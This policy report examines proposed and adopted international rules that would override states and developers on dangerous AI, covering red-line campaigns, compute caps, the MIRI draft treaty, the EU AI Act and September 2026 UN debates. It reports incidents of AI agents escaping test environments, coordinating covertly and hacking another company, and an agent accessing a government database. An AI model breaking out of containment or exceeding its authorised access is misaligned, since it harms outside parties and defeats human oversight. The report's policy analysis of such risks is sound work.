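# International rules that would override states and companies on dangerous uses of AI

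## What is an override rule, and whose decisions would it replace?

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI), and the states they operate in, make most of the decisions about how it is built and used. A bad decision can harm people in other countries. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, had accessed a government database of health statistics. The American company OpenAI had built the agent, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Researchers, campaigners and some heads of government want international rules that would take some of these decisions away from individual states and companies.

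An override rule is a legally binding international rule on dangerous uses of AI that takes effect when a stated trigger occurs and prevails over a contrary decision by a state or developer. The trigger may be an event, a measurement or an official finding. A developer is a company or public body that trains AI models. Until the trigger occurs, states and developers remain free to decide for themselves whether to build, use or release a system.

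Many documents about AI resemble override rules but lack one of their features. Nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November 2026, accepting that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But the declaration is a diplomatic statement, and a signatory would not breach a treaty by ignoring it. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds its parties under international law. With narrow legal exceptions, it binds only the states that have accepted it. So a state usually agrees to an override in advance, and the rule then prevails over what that state would later prefer to do.

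### State discretion and company discretion

A state's discretion comes from its sovereignty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts a definition of sovereignty as "complete autonomy and self-determination over its internal and external affairs", and adds that international agreements in practice constrain how states exercise it. Several governments want to keep those constraints light on AI. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Russia's delegate wanted humans to keep control of AI, with each state deciding on the controls at national level. Both positions concern who decides how to respond to the risk, and neither denies that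 the risk exists.

Developers decide for themselves whatever the law leaves open, and the larger ones have written safety policies to govern those decisions. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, originally committed in its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

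Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one stopped while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. A company can rewrite a limit it set for itself. Whether or not its reasoning is sincere, Anthropic says it would accept a stricter limit if its competitors had to accept it too.

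### From a duty to report to an order to stop

Some rules override decisions more than others. Under a duty to report, a state or developer may still do as it likes but must tell others when something goes wrong. The Paris signatories took a small step towards such a duty when they recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* describes a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Governments choose what to send through such a channel. A binding duty would remove that choice, but the state or developer would still make the decisions about its AI system.

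A duty to meet and consult is more demanding, because a state has to hear objections to what it is doing. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability that triggers a response. The call is not binding, and it leaves open what states would have to do once they met.

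A ban replaces a state's or company's own decision about whether to go ahead. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains two strengths of ban. AI work that stays far from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, falls under a ban with exceptions. Some of that work may go ahead, but only under international supervision and only by parties to the treaty. The ban on superintelligence itself is absolute. Each party undertakes not to develop it, deploy it or seek to do either "by any means", with no exception for promised benefits or safeguards. A ban with exceptions moves discretion to a supervisor, who decides which exceptions to grant. An absolute ban gives a supervisor less to decide, though someone must still judge whether a given project falls under it.

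An order to stop a particular system is narrower than a ban but may be more intrusive, since it directly interferes with a company's operations. One precedent is the "termination principle" in the Universal Guidelines for AI (2018), an obligation to shut down any AI system over which people can no longer ensure meaningful control. Such an order might have applied in July 2026, when, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Under a binding rule, an outside body could have ordered OpenAI to shut those agents down whether or not the company agreed. In Paris, developers committed to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but the developer would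 still decide when to use them.

### Uses, behaviour and development

A rule of any strength can apply to what people do with AI, to what AI systems do or are able to do, or to how developers make them. The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its list of examples includes forbidden uses, such as giving an AI system nuclear launch authority, and forbidden behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human authorisation.

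Rules on development apply before a system is finished, often before anyone knows what it will do. The most common proposal is a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model on data so that it acquires its abilities, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on rules for developing frontier systems, but notes that states could equally regulate a particular use, such as lethal autonomous weapons.

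All three sorts of rule could address biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the Security Council a narrow agreement against using AI to develop them, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This rule on use would apply to the would-be weapon maker and leave every model on the market, so it would help only if it deterred him or somebody caught him in time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests forbidding the deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. That rule would apply to the developer, and someone would first have to test what the model can do. A compute cap of the kind Finke examines could be applied by counting operations, without any finding about weapons, but it would also stop a very large model that nobody could have used to cause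 harm. Progress would continue under the cap because, as Finke points out, better data and better algorithms would keep improving models trained below the limit.

The categories overlap. For example, the campaign's list of behaviours includes bans on *releasing* certain cyberattack agents and on *developing* systems that nobody can switch off. The important questions about any rule are whose decision it replaces and at what point in a system's life.

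### The argument from harm across borders

The usual argument for letting anyone but the state concerned make the decision is that the state would not bear most of the loss if things went wrong. Suppose a project will gain its state 50 units of whatever people value, but carries a 1% chance of a disaster with a total loss of 20,000 units, spread evenly across 100 countries.

| | The state | The world |
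|---|---|---|
| Gain from the project | 50 | 50 |
| Loss if disaster strikes | 200 | 20,000 |
| Expected loss, at 1% | 2 | 200 |
| Balance | +48 | −150 |

The state goes ahead because it expects to gain more than it loses, and it need not be malicious or badly informed to do so. For the world as a whole, the expected losses are greater than the gains. The state would proceed at any risk of disaster below 25%, but the world loses on balance at any risk above 0.25%. When the risk is between those two figures, a self-interested state would approve a project that the world would be better off without.

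If all 100 countries run such a project and the expected losses add up, each country gains 50 and expects to lose 200, which leaves it 150 worse off than if nobody had started. Yet each country still does better by going ahead, because its own project adds 50 to its gains and only 2 to its expected losses. Anthropic describes the same trap among companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues more generally that even well-meaning actors face competitive incentives to neglect AI's security risks and other costs that fall on outsiders. In this version, a state has a selfish reason to accept an override, provided it binds everyone.

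That reason weakens when only a few countries can run the project. With two capable states, each gains 50 and expects to lose 4, so both would rather have no rule. The other 98 countries expect to lose 4 each and gain nothing. The real distribution of frontier AI looks more like this case. Finke puts the United States in the lead, with China, the next closest state, around seven months behind. Neither country appears among the signatories of the Finnish-hosted call or the Paris Declaration. The arithmetic suggests that the states whose consent matters most may have the least to gain from giving it, though it does not establish these two countries' motives. The exception is a disaster that would also ruin the state that caused it. If that state's own share of the loss were above 5,000 units, a 1% risk would be enough to stop it without any treaty, as long as it believed that estimate of the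 risk.

The example depends on several assumptions. One is that the risk is known, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate it from. If the true risk were 0.2%, the world's expected loss would be 40 and the project would be worth having, so an error by a factor of five would reverse the conclusion. The example also measures gains and losses in the same units, when the gain might be cheaper medicine or a lead over a rival and the loss might be lives. Finally, it gives the whole gain to one state. A project whose benefits spread abroad as widely as its risks could still be good for the world, which is why Finke counts forgone benefits as a serious drawback of restricting development.

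An unstated assumption in the example is that the overseer, meaning whoever applies the rule, will make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the state would. Suppose that some projects are like the one above, the rest carry no risk, and the overseer cannot tell them apart and blocks them all. The world is 150 units better off for each dangerous project blocked and 50 units worse off for each harmless one, so override does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of the projects are dangerous. An overseer better able to tell them apart would do better, but it would also attract pressure. Finke expects companies to try to meet the formal conditions for lifting a limit regardless of what those conditions are for, and thinks other actors may try to keep restrictions in place after development has become safe.

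Two difficulties follow from this and affect every proposal for an override rule. The first is the specification problem, the difficulty of wording a rule so that it covers dangerous cases but not harmless ones. One of the campaign's sample red lines would forbid the development of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This could mean systems able to copy themselves without authorisation, or any self-copying system whose makers lacked permission. An authorised project might be forbidden on the first reading and lawful on the second. The other difficulty is legitimacy, an institution's right to make binding decisions, as distinct from its power to enforce them. Someone has to choose between the two readings, and a state that would have chosen differently will ask why it should defer. Finke considers a council of experts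 for a related task, deciding when to relax a limit on AI. He warns that states might see the council's disagreements with them as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join.

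## What binding limits have researchers and campaigners drafted?

Most of the available wording for an override rule comes from scientists, campaigners and research institutes, who disagree about what to forbid. Some would ban particular uses or behaviours of AI but otherwise let developers build powerful systems. Others would ban all systems beyond a certain point, whatever their purpose.

### Red lines without a fixed list

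In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a consensus statement containing five red lines. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers and regulators about its ability to do these things. The scientists looked mainly to national regulators, working to a shared global standard, to hold developers to these limits. Their statement sets out principles but contains no treaty text for states to sign.

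Eighteen months later, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly. Launched in September 2025, it urges governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers add ten sample prohibitions. Six concern uses: AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, AI that passes itself off as human, sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation involving children, and mass persuasion beyond the skill of human experts. The other four concern what systems can do. Only two of the ten, on self-replication and on systems that nobody can switch off, would forbid development. The other eight forbid a use, a release or a deployment, so a developer could still build the model and keep it in the laboratory.

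Several of the sample red lines have conditions, although red lines are supposed to be absolute. One would allow an AI system to hold a human-sounding conversation if it discloses that it is an AI. Another would require systems made for children to undergo a child-rights assessment before release, which is closer to a licensing requirement than to a ban.

The campaign does not insist on any of the ten. Scientists and diplomats would have to negotiate the list, and specialists could draft parts of it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, began listing possible misuses of AI in its field in a March 2026 report. Leaving the list open probably helped the campaign attract more than 300 prominent signatories and 90 organisations. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the campaign group PauseAI, who presumably disagree about how much AI development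 to allow. Because the list is open, a signature is weak evidence of support for any particular ban.

The organisers see signs of agreement in six workshops they held across five countries. The same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Mass surveillance, which is on the sample list, is not among these dangers. The organisers say the topics surfaced independently, though one campaign convened all the workshops. Agreeing that cyberattacks are a problem is also much easier than agreeing on the wording of a rule that forbids some of them.

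The treaty the campaign envisages would bind states, which would then bind companies through national law. Governments would license advanced systems, order audits and set penalties. An independent body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that systems from every country complied. States would keep some choice over methods but could not allow a forbidden use.

With less than a month to go, governments have not met the end-of-2026 target. The closest they have come to an agreement is November's non-binding Paris Declaration. The campaign called for the rules to be in operation by the end of 2026, but its own timetable had treaty talks only starting by then, through either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them. Neither appears to have happened.

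Supporters were still pressing for action in the autumn. In September two signatories, Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons organisation, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. A week later, when world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

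### From a compute cap to a full treaty text

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban the development of any AI system that needed more than an agreed amount of computation, rather than list dangerous uses. States would also prepare and test emergency plans, open new communication channels, protect whistleblowers and promise not to enter an AI arms race. They would later negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the treaty. The proposal is now mainly of historical interest, but more recent drafts keep its central idea.

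A cap on its own would not stop progress, as Finke pointed out. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft that tries to prevent this progress by limiting research as well. Four of its staff wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as an illustration for governments to rework. One of them, Scher (2025), had presented the plan that August in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and acknowledged that it would be hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when checking compliance. A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, carries a disclaimer that its writers are neither policymakers nor well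 versed in international law.

### The MIRI draft, article by article

**Article I** bans superintelligence outright. Each member state must also prevent work within its borders that would "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Non-members would lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop them. The MIRI draft is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but goes further, on the grounds that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty. The draft treats a single superintelligence as being as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

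Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system for that ability, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would therefore only need to count operations, without having to prove what the developer intended. The drawback is that the presumption would also apply to a company that trained an oversized weather model without permission.

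**Article III** creates an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which sets policy and can act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, oversees research controls and proposes changes to the limits, but either council member can veto its actions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either country could end it by withholding approval.

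**Article IV** bans training runs above a ceiling (10²⁴ FLOP in the draft) and does not restrict small ones. For runs in between, the developer must submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only techniques from an approved list. It also needs written permission from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. A Brazilian company would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments for a medium-sized run, even if Brazil had approved it. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying signs. It can also exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

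Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that ceiling by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The MIRI draft accepts that nobody can stop people using those models, so it forbids only large amounts of further training on them.

**Article V** requires members to move AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days, except for clusters with no more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. A secret training run on one 16-H100 cluster would reach the bottom of the monitored range in around a week, but would need about two years to reach the ceiling, which is a hundred times higher.

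The later articles cover the spread of chips (Article VI), restricted research and how to check on it (VIII and IX), inspections and whistleblowers (X), disputes (XI), protective action against violators (XII) and evaluations of models trained in the monitored range (XIII).

### Limits on research

The research limits are the most unusual part of the draft, and its authors concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The draft would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or would defeat the treaty's monitoring. Research on narrow applications could continue, as could techniques such as better prompting, at least under the draft's definition of frontier methods, which includes only those that change a model's parameters (the numbers it acquires in training).

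Their reasoning begins with the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, which has been falling by a factor of about three each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation as the ceiling would allow. At that rate, a developer could lawfully train an equally capable model one year later. Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually consumer computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

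Progress can also come in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A method unlike today's might need so few chips that limits on hardware would no longer help.

This is a good argument that a compute cap alone would not last, but a weaker one that research limits would work, since ideas are easier to hide than data centres. The paper's answer is that few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers could reveal violations. That estimate is based on the current way of building AI. If a different approach succeeded, different people might have the relevant expertise.

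### Starting in stages

The authors acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they suggest a staged version. States would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full limits, as they have often done in arms control. This is in tension with the authors' argument against pausing later, which is that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that chips and algorithms improve in the meantime. Those improvements would continue during the treaty's early stages, so the limits might have to be stricter by the time they took effect. A staged treaty may still be the only option, but the authors would need to recalculate the ceiling, which they based on mid-2025 algorithms.

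### The 2026 calls to ban superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 compute-cap draft, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. He published his proposal, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), in the online magazine *Persuasion* on 24 June.

The article is an outline and has no treaty clauses. Miotti proposes that the United States ban the development of superintelligence at home, then agree on an international ban with other countries. Each member would enforce the ban on its own territory and could respond to attempts to develop superintelligence elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. He names no international body and sets no technical limit. He argues that the ban is feasible for now because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and because satellites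 can detect large data centres. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware could make the technology impossible to monitor.

Miotti argues that rivals can cooperate because nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But those states refrained from using weapons they already had, while his treaty would have to stop states from acquiring the technology at all. Efforts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons have been less successful, as MIRI's own list of exceptions shows.

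Miotti repeated the demand on 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

### The proposals compared

| Text | What it would forbid | Who would be bound | Who would act | Left to national choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | Developing AI above an agreed amount of computation | Member states and their developers | An agency still to be negotiated | Systems below the cap |
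| Beijing statement, 2024 | Five behaviours, including self-copying and help with weapons of mass destruction | Nobody directly, as it is a statement of principle | National regulators with a shared standard | The form of domestic regulation |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | No fixed list, but ten samples, two of them on development | Member states and, through them, companies | National regulators and an independent international body | Licensing, audits and penalties |
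| MIRI draft, 2025 | Superintelligence, large training runs and research leading towards it | Member states, their developers and researchers, with pressure on non-members | A US–China council and a technical body | Use of existing models, small training runs and small chip clusters |
| Miotti, 2026 article | Developing superintelligence | Member states, with pressure on non-members | Member states themselves | Enforcement at home |

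### Forbidding a use or forbidding the system

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, argues that banning uses of AI restricts freedom less than banning systems, because the same system can do good and harm. His reply to Miotti, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, gives the example of a system that could design a deadly virus but could also help develop a vaccine against it. A ban on the system would prevent both. Kaplan would let regulators test and approve the more powerful systems, but he wants the law to "limit what we are permitted to do with AI" and not to abolish a class of AI.

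Kaplan also asks what Miotti would ban. No test separates superintelligence from today's systems, or research that leads to it from research that does not, so he thinks an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw the frontier models already on sale. This is a serious problem for Miotti's article, which offers no test. It is less serious for the MIRI draft, which measures computation instead and leaves existing models in use, but the draft avoids vagueness only by forbidding much that may be harmless.

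Supporters of a development ban reply that a use ban depends on controlling the users. The MIRI draft argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments must police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which would take more invasive measures. This complicates the claim about freedom. A development ban takes away more choices than a use ban, but mainly from a few companies and specialists, while enforcing a use ban could mean watching what millions of people do with their AI systems. Supporters of a development ban also doubt that defences such as Kaplan's vaccine would always arrive in time, since an attacker may have the technology for a while before the defence is ready.

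The deeper disagreement is over whether there has to be a culpable user. Kaplan thinks there does, because in his view computers have no goals beyond their instructions. His example is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the agents to attempt advanced attacks as part of a test, and after breaking out they simply finished the task and reported back. He may be right that they had no goals of their own, but they broke into another company's systems without any customer misusing a product. A rule on how developers test their systems might have prevented this, but a ban aimed at customers would not have.

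The better type of ban therefore depends on the danger. A use ban is the natural way to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because only a few governments could break it and the same model might do harmless work elsewhere. A system that copies itself without permission may have no user to restrain, which is presumably why the *Global Call*'s line on such systems extends to development.

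## Which limits have governments accepted, and which have they refused?

Governments have accepted much less than researchers and campaigners have proposed. Their strictest joint rules, which apply in the European Union (EU), ban certain uses of AI. No treaty lets an outside body stop a company or state from building a frontier model, and in September 2026 the American president publicly rejected international control of AI.

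### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. States outside Europe may also join the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, uses interviews and official documents to reconstruct how governments negotiated it.

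A state that joins must apply its existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, from a system's design to its retirement. The treaty lists seven principles, including privacy, non-discrimination and reliability, and requires states to take measures proportionate to the risk. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions before an authority. States must also keep assessing the risks, and their authorities should be able to ban or suspend particular applications. This last provision is the closest the treaty has to an override rule, but it falls well short of one because each state decides for itself whether to ban anything.

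The treaty has large exemptions. Its duties apply when a government office, or a contractor acting on its behalf, uses an AI system to decide visa applications. They do not apply when an intelligence service uses the same system for national security, although the text records an understanding that such work respects international law. If an airline uses the system to screen passengers, whether the duties apply depends on the airline's government, because each state chooses whether and how to apply the treaty to private companies and must declare its choice when it ratifies.

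The OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face was a private company's own project, so the treaty's main duties would have covered it only if the United States had ratified the treaty and chosen to apply those duties to companies.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, on behalf of its 27 members, were among the treaty's ten signatories in September 2024. Seven more, including Canada, Japan and Ukraine, had signed by September 2025. But a signature only signals that a state intends to join, and the duties become binding when it ratifies. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Hoxtell's chronology, which runs to December 2025, lists 17 signatories and no ratifications. The EU's ratification was still a proposal, which the European Commission, its executive, had sent to member governments that June.

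### Who wanted the exemptions

Opposing sides in the negotiations sought the two exemptions. According to Hoxtell, the Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out. The American negotiators would accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, which prevailed.

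On national security, the Americans wanted the wider treaty. They argued that a country such as China should not be able to join while exempting its security services. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping security matters out of the EU's own AI law. The Europeans won this time, so countries that join can exempt their security services.

The Commission and many EU governments preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. They could give way on rules for companies because EU law was about to bind companies in their own market. Campaign groups wanted explicit bans on unacceptable uses, and some also wanted duties on early research, but governments kept them out of the drafting group and classified its documents. The campaigners did secure a requirement to assess the effects of AI on human rights and democracy. Companies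 had little to fight for, and their attendance dropped considerably after a full draft appeared in July 2023.

Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions will probably limit what the treaty achieves, though its flexibility may help it last and attract members. This history is discouraging for anyone hoping to negotiate an override rule. The negotiating governments were mostly friendly democracies, China was absent, and the draft banned nothing by name, yet they still exempted their security services and left most company activity to national choice. However, they negotiated before the incidents of 2026 and focused more on discrimination and privacy than on catastrophe. Governments might give up more discretion to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent those harms.

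### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a much stronger law. The original text of Article 5 bans eight practices. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states and overrides conflicting national law, so a national government cannot allow a banned practice simply by passing its own law.

| Banned practice | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by hidden or deceptive techniques | Manipulation unlikely to cause significant harm |
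| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploitation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Lawful evaluations for a specific purpose |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Support for human assessments based on verifiable facts |
| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images | Targeted collection |
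| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification of people in public places by police | Searches for victims and for suspects in listed serious crimes, and responses to imminent threats |

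These bans took effect in February 2025 and apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as to European ones. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Two of the eight, on social scoring and manipulation, resemble sample red lines from the *Global Call*. But the list does not cover biological weapons, nuclear launches or systems that copy themselves. It restricts the sale and use of AI, not its development. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks.

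The EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded military purposes but did not mention national security, as Hoxtell recounts. The final text added national security after member governments objected that the EU's founding treaties leave security to them. An army using live face recognition solely for defence therefore does not have to justify it under one of the Act's exceptions, as a police force must.

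The Act shows that states will accept rules that override their discretion, and even heavy fines on their companies. But even these states, which already shared a market, a parliament and a court, kept control over the uses of AI that matter most to their own power.

### The calls for control in September 2026

When world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026, discussion of AI had shifted from rights to loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation reported that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

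Norway and Finland led the most widely supported initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September. Its 22 signatories, most of them presidents or prime ministers, came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France and the United Kingdom did not sign, although both supported stronger controls that week.

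The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can obtain expertise and trustworthy evaluations. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

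The leaders asked for less than the press coverage suggested. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the Call as a demand for binding international oversight, and Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, wrote of binding safety measures. The word "binding" does not occur in the Call's text. The "mandatory" testing would be part of protocols that companies write themselves and can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its own in February. The proposed institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but it would have no power to stop anyone, so the developer could continue training the model.

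Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further on 26 September, telling the General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar reported. He also suggested an institution to do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He wanted clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. But he thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, likewise called for a common legal framework.

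A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and usually leaves the hard limits for later. Garekar mentions the UN's 1992 climate convention as a model. Its members did not agree on binding emissions targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. An AI convention like this could attract many members early because they would be promising little, but rules that override states and companies would have to come in a second agreement, which any member could decline to join.

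UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said the countries leading the technology must share information about new dangers, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). As reported, his proposal was for coordination and stated no limit on any system.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its Security Council presidency that month to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting was a briefing, a format for statements rather than votes on resolutions, so the Council was not deciding whether to use its legal power to bind states.

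France argued that AI was making expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, Shang and Tan reported. He urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make controlling AI central to the G20 when the United Kingdom takes over its presidency next year. He wanted a single set of global standards, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

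China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for unity and for equal attention to development and security. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports the fuller account of China's position that he gave at another Council debate on 24 November. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. It also wants states to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, and it opposes using a technological lead to interfere in other countries' affairs.

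Unlike the United States, China supports global governance in principle, but nothing in these reported remarks would restrict a Chinese developer. The complaint about barriers is presumably about American controls on chip exports. That complaint would also be an awkward starting point for a treaty like the MIRI draft, which relies on denying chips to countries that stay out.

Russia objected both to the idea and to the Council as the venue. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council, that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats, and that the West would therefore try to impose its own interests on everyone, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He preferred specialist forums such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. He would leave human control to each state, through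 measures such as limits on where and how long a system operates and the ability to step in and switch it off. He said any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

Consensus would give every participating state a veto over a rule that might later override it. Repkin's point about the Security Council's membership is fair, and many developing countries agree with it, but it doesn't fully explain Russia's position, because Russia is a permanent member and can already veto any measure it dislikes.

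Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. He warned against global governance and said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures. He also offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners.

### What the companies asked for

The heads of two American companies asked the Council for roughly what the US government was refusing. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to Borenstein and Peltz. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity.

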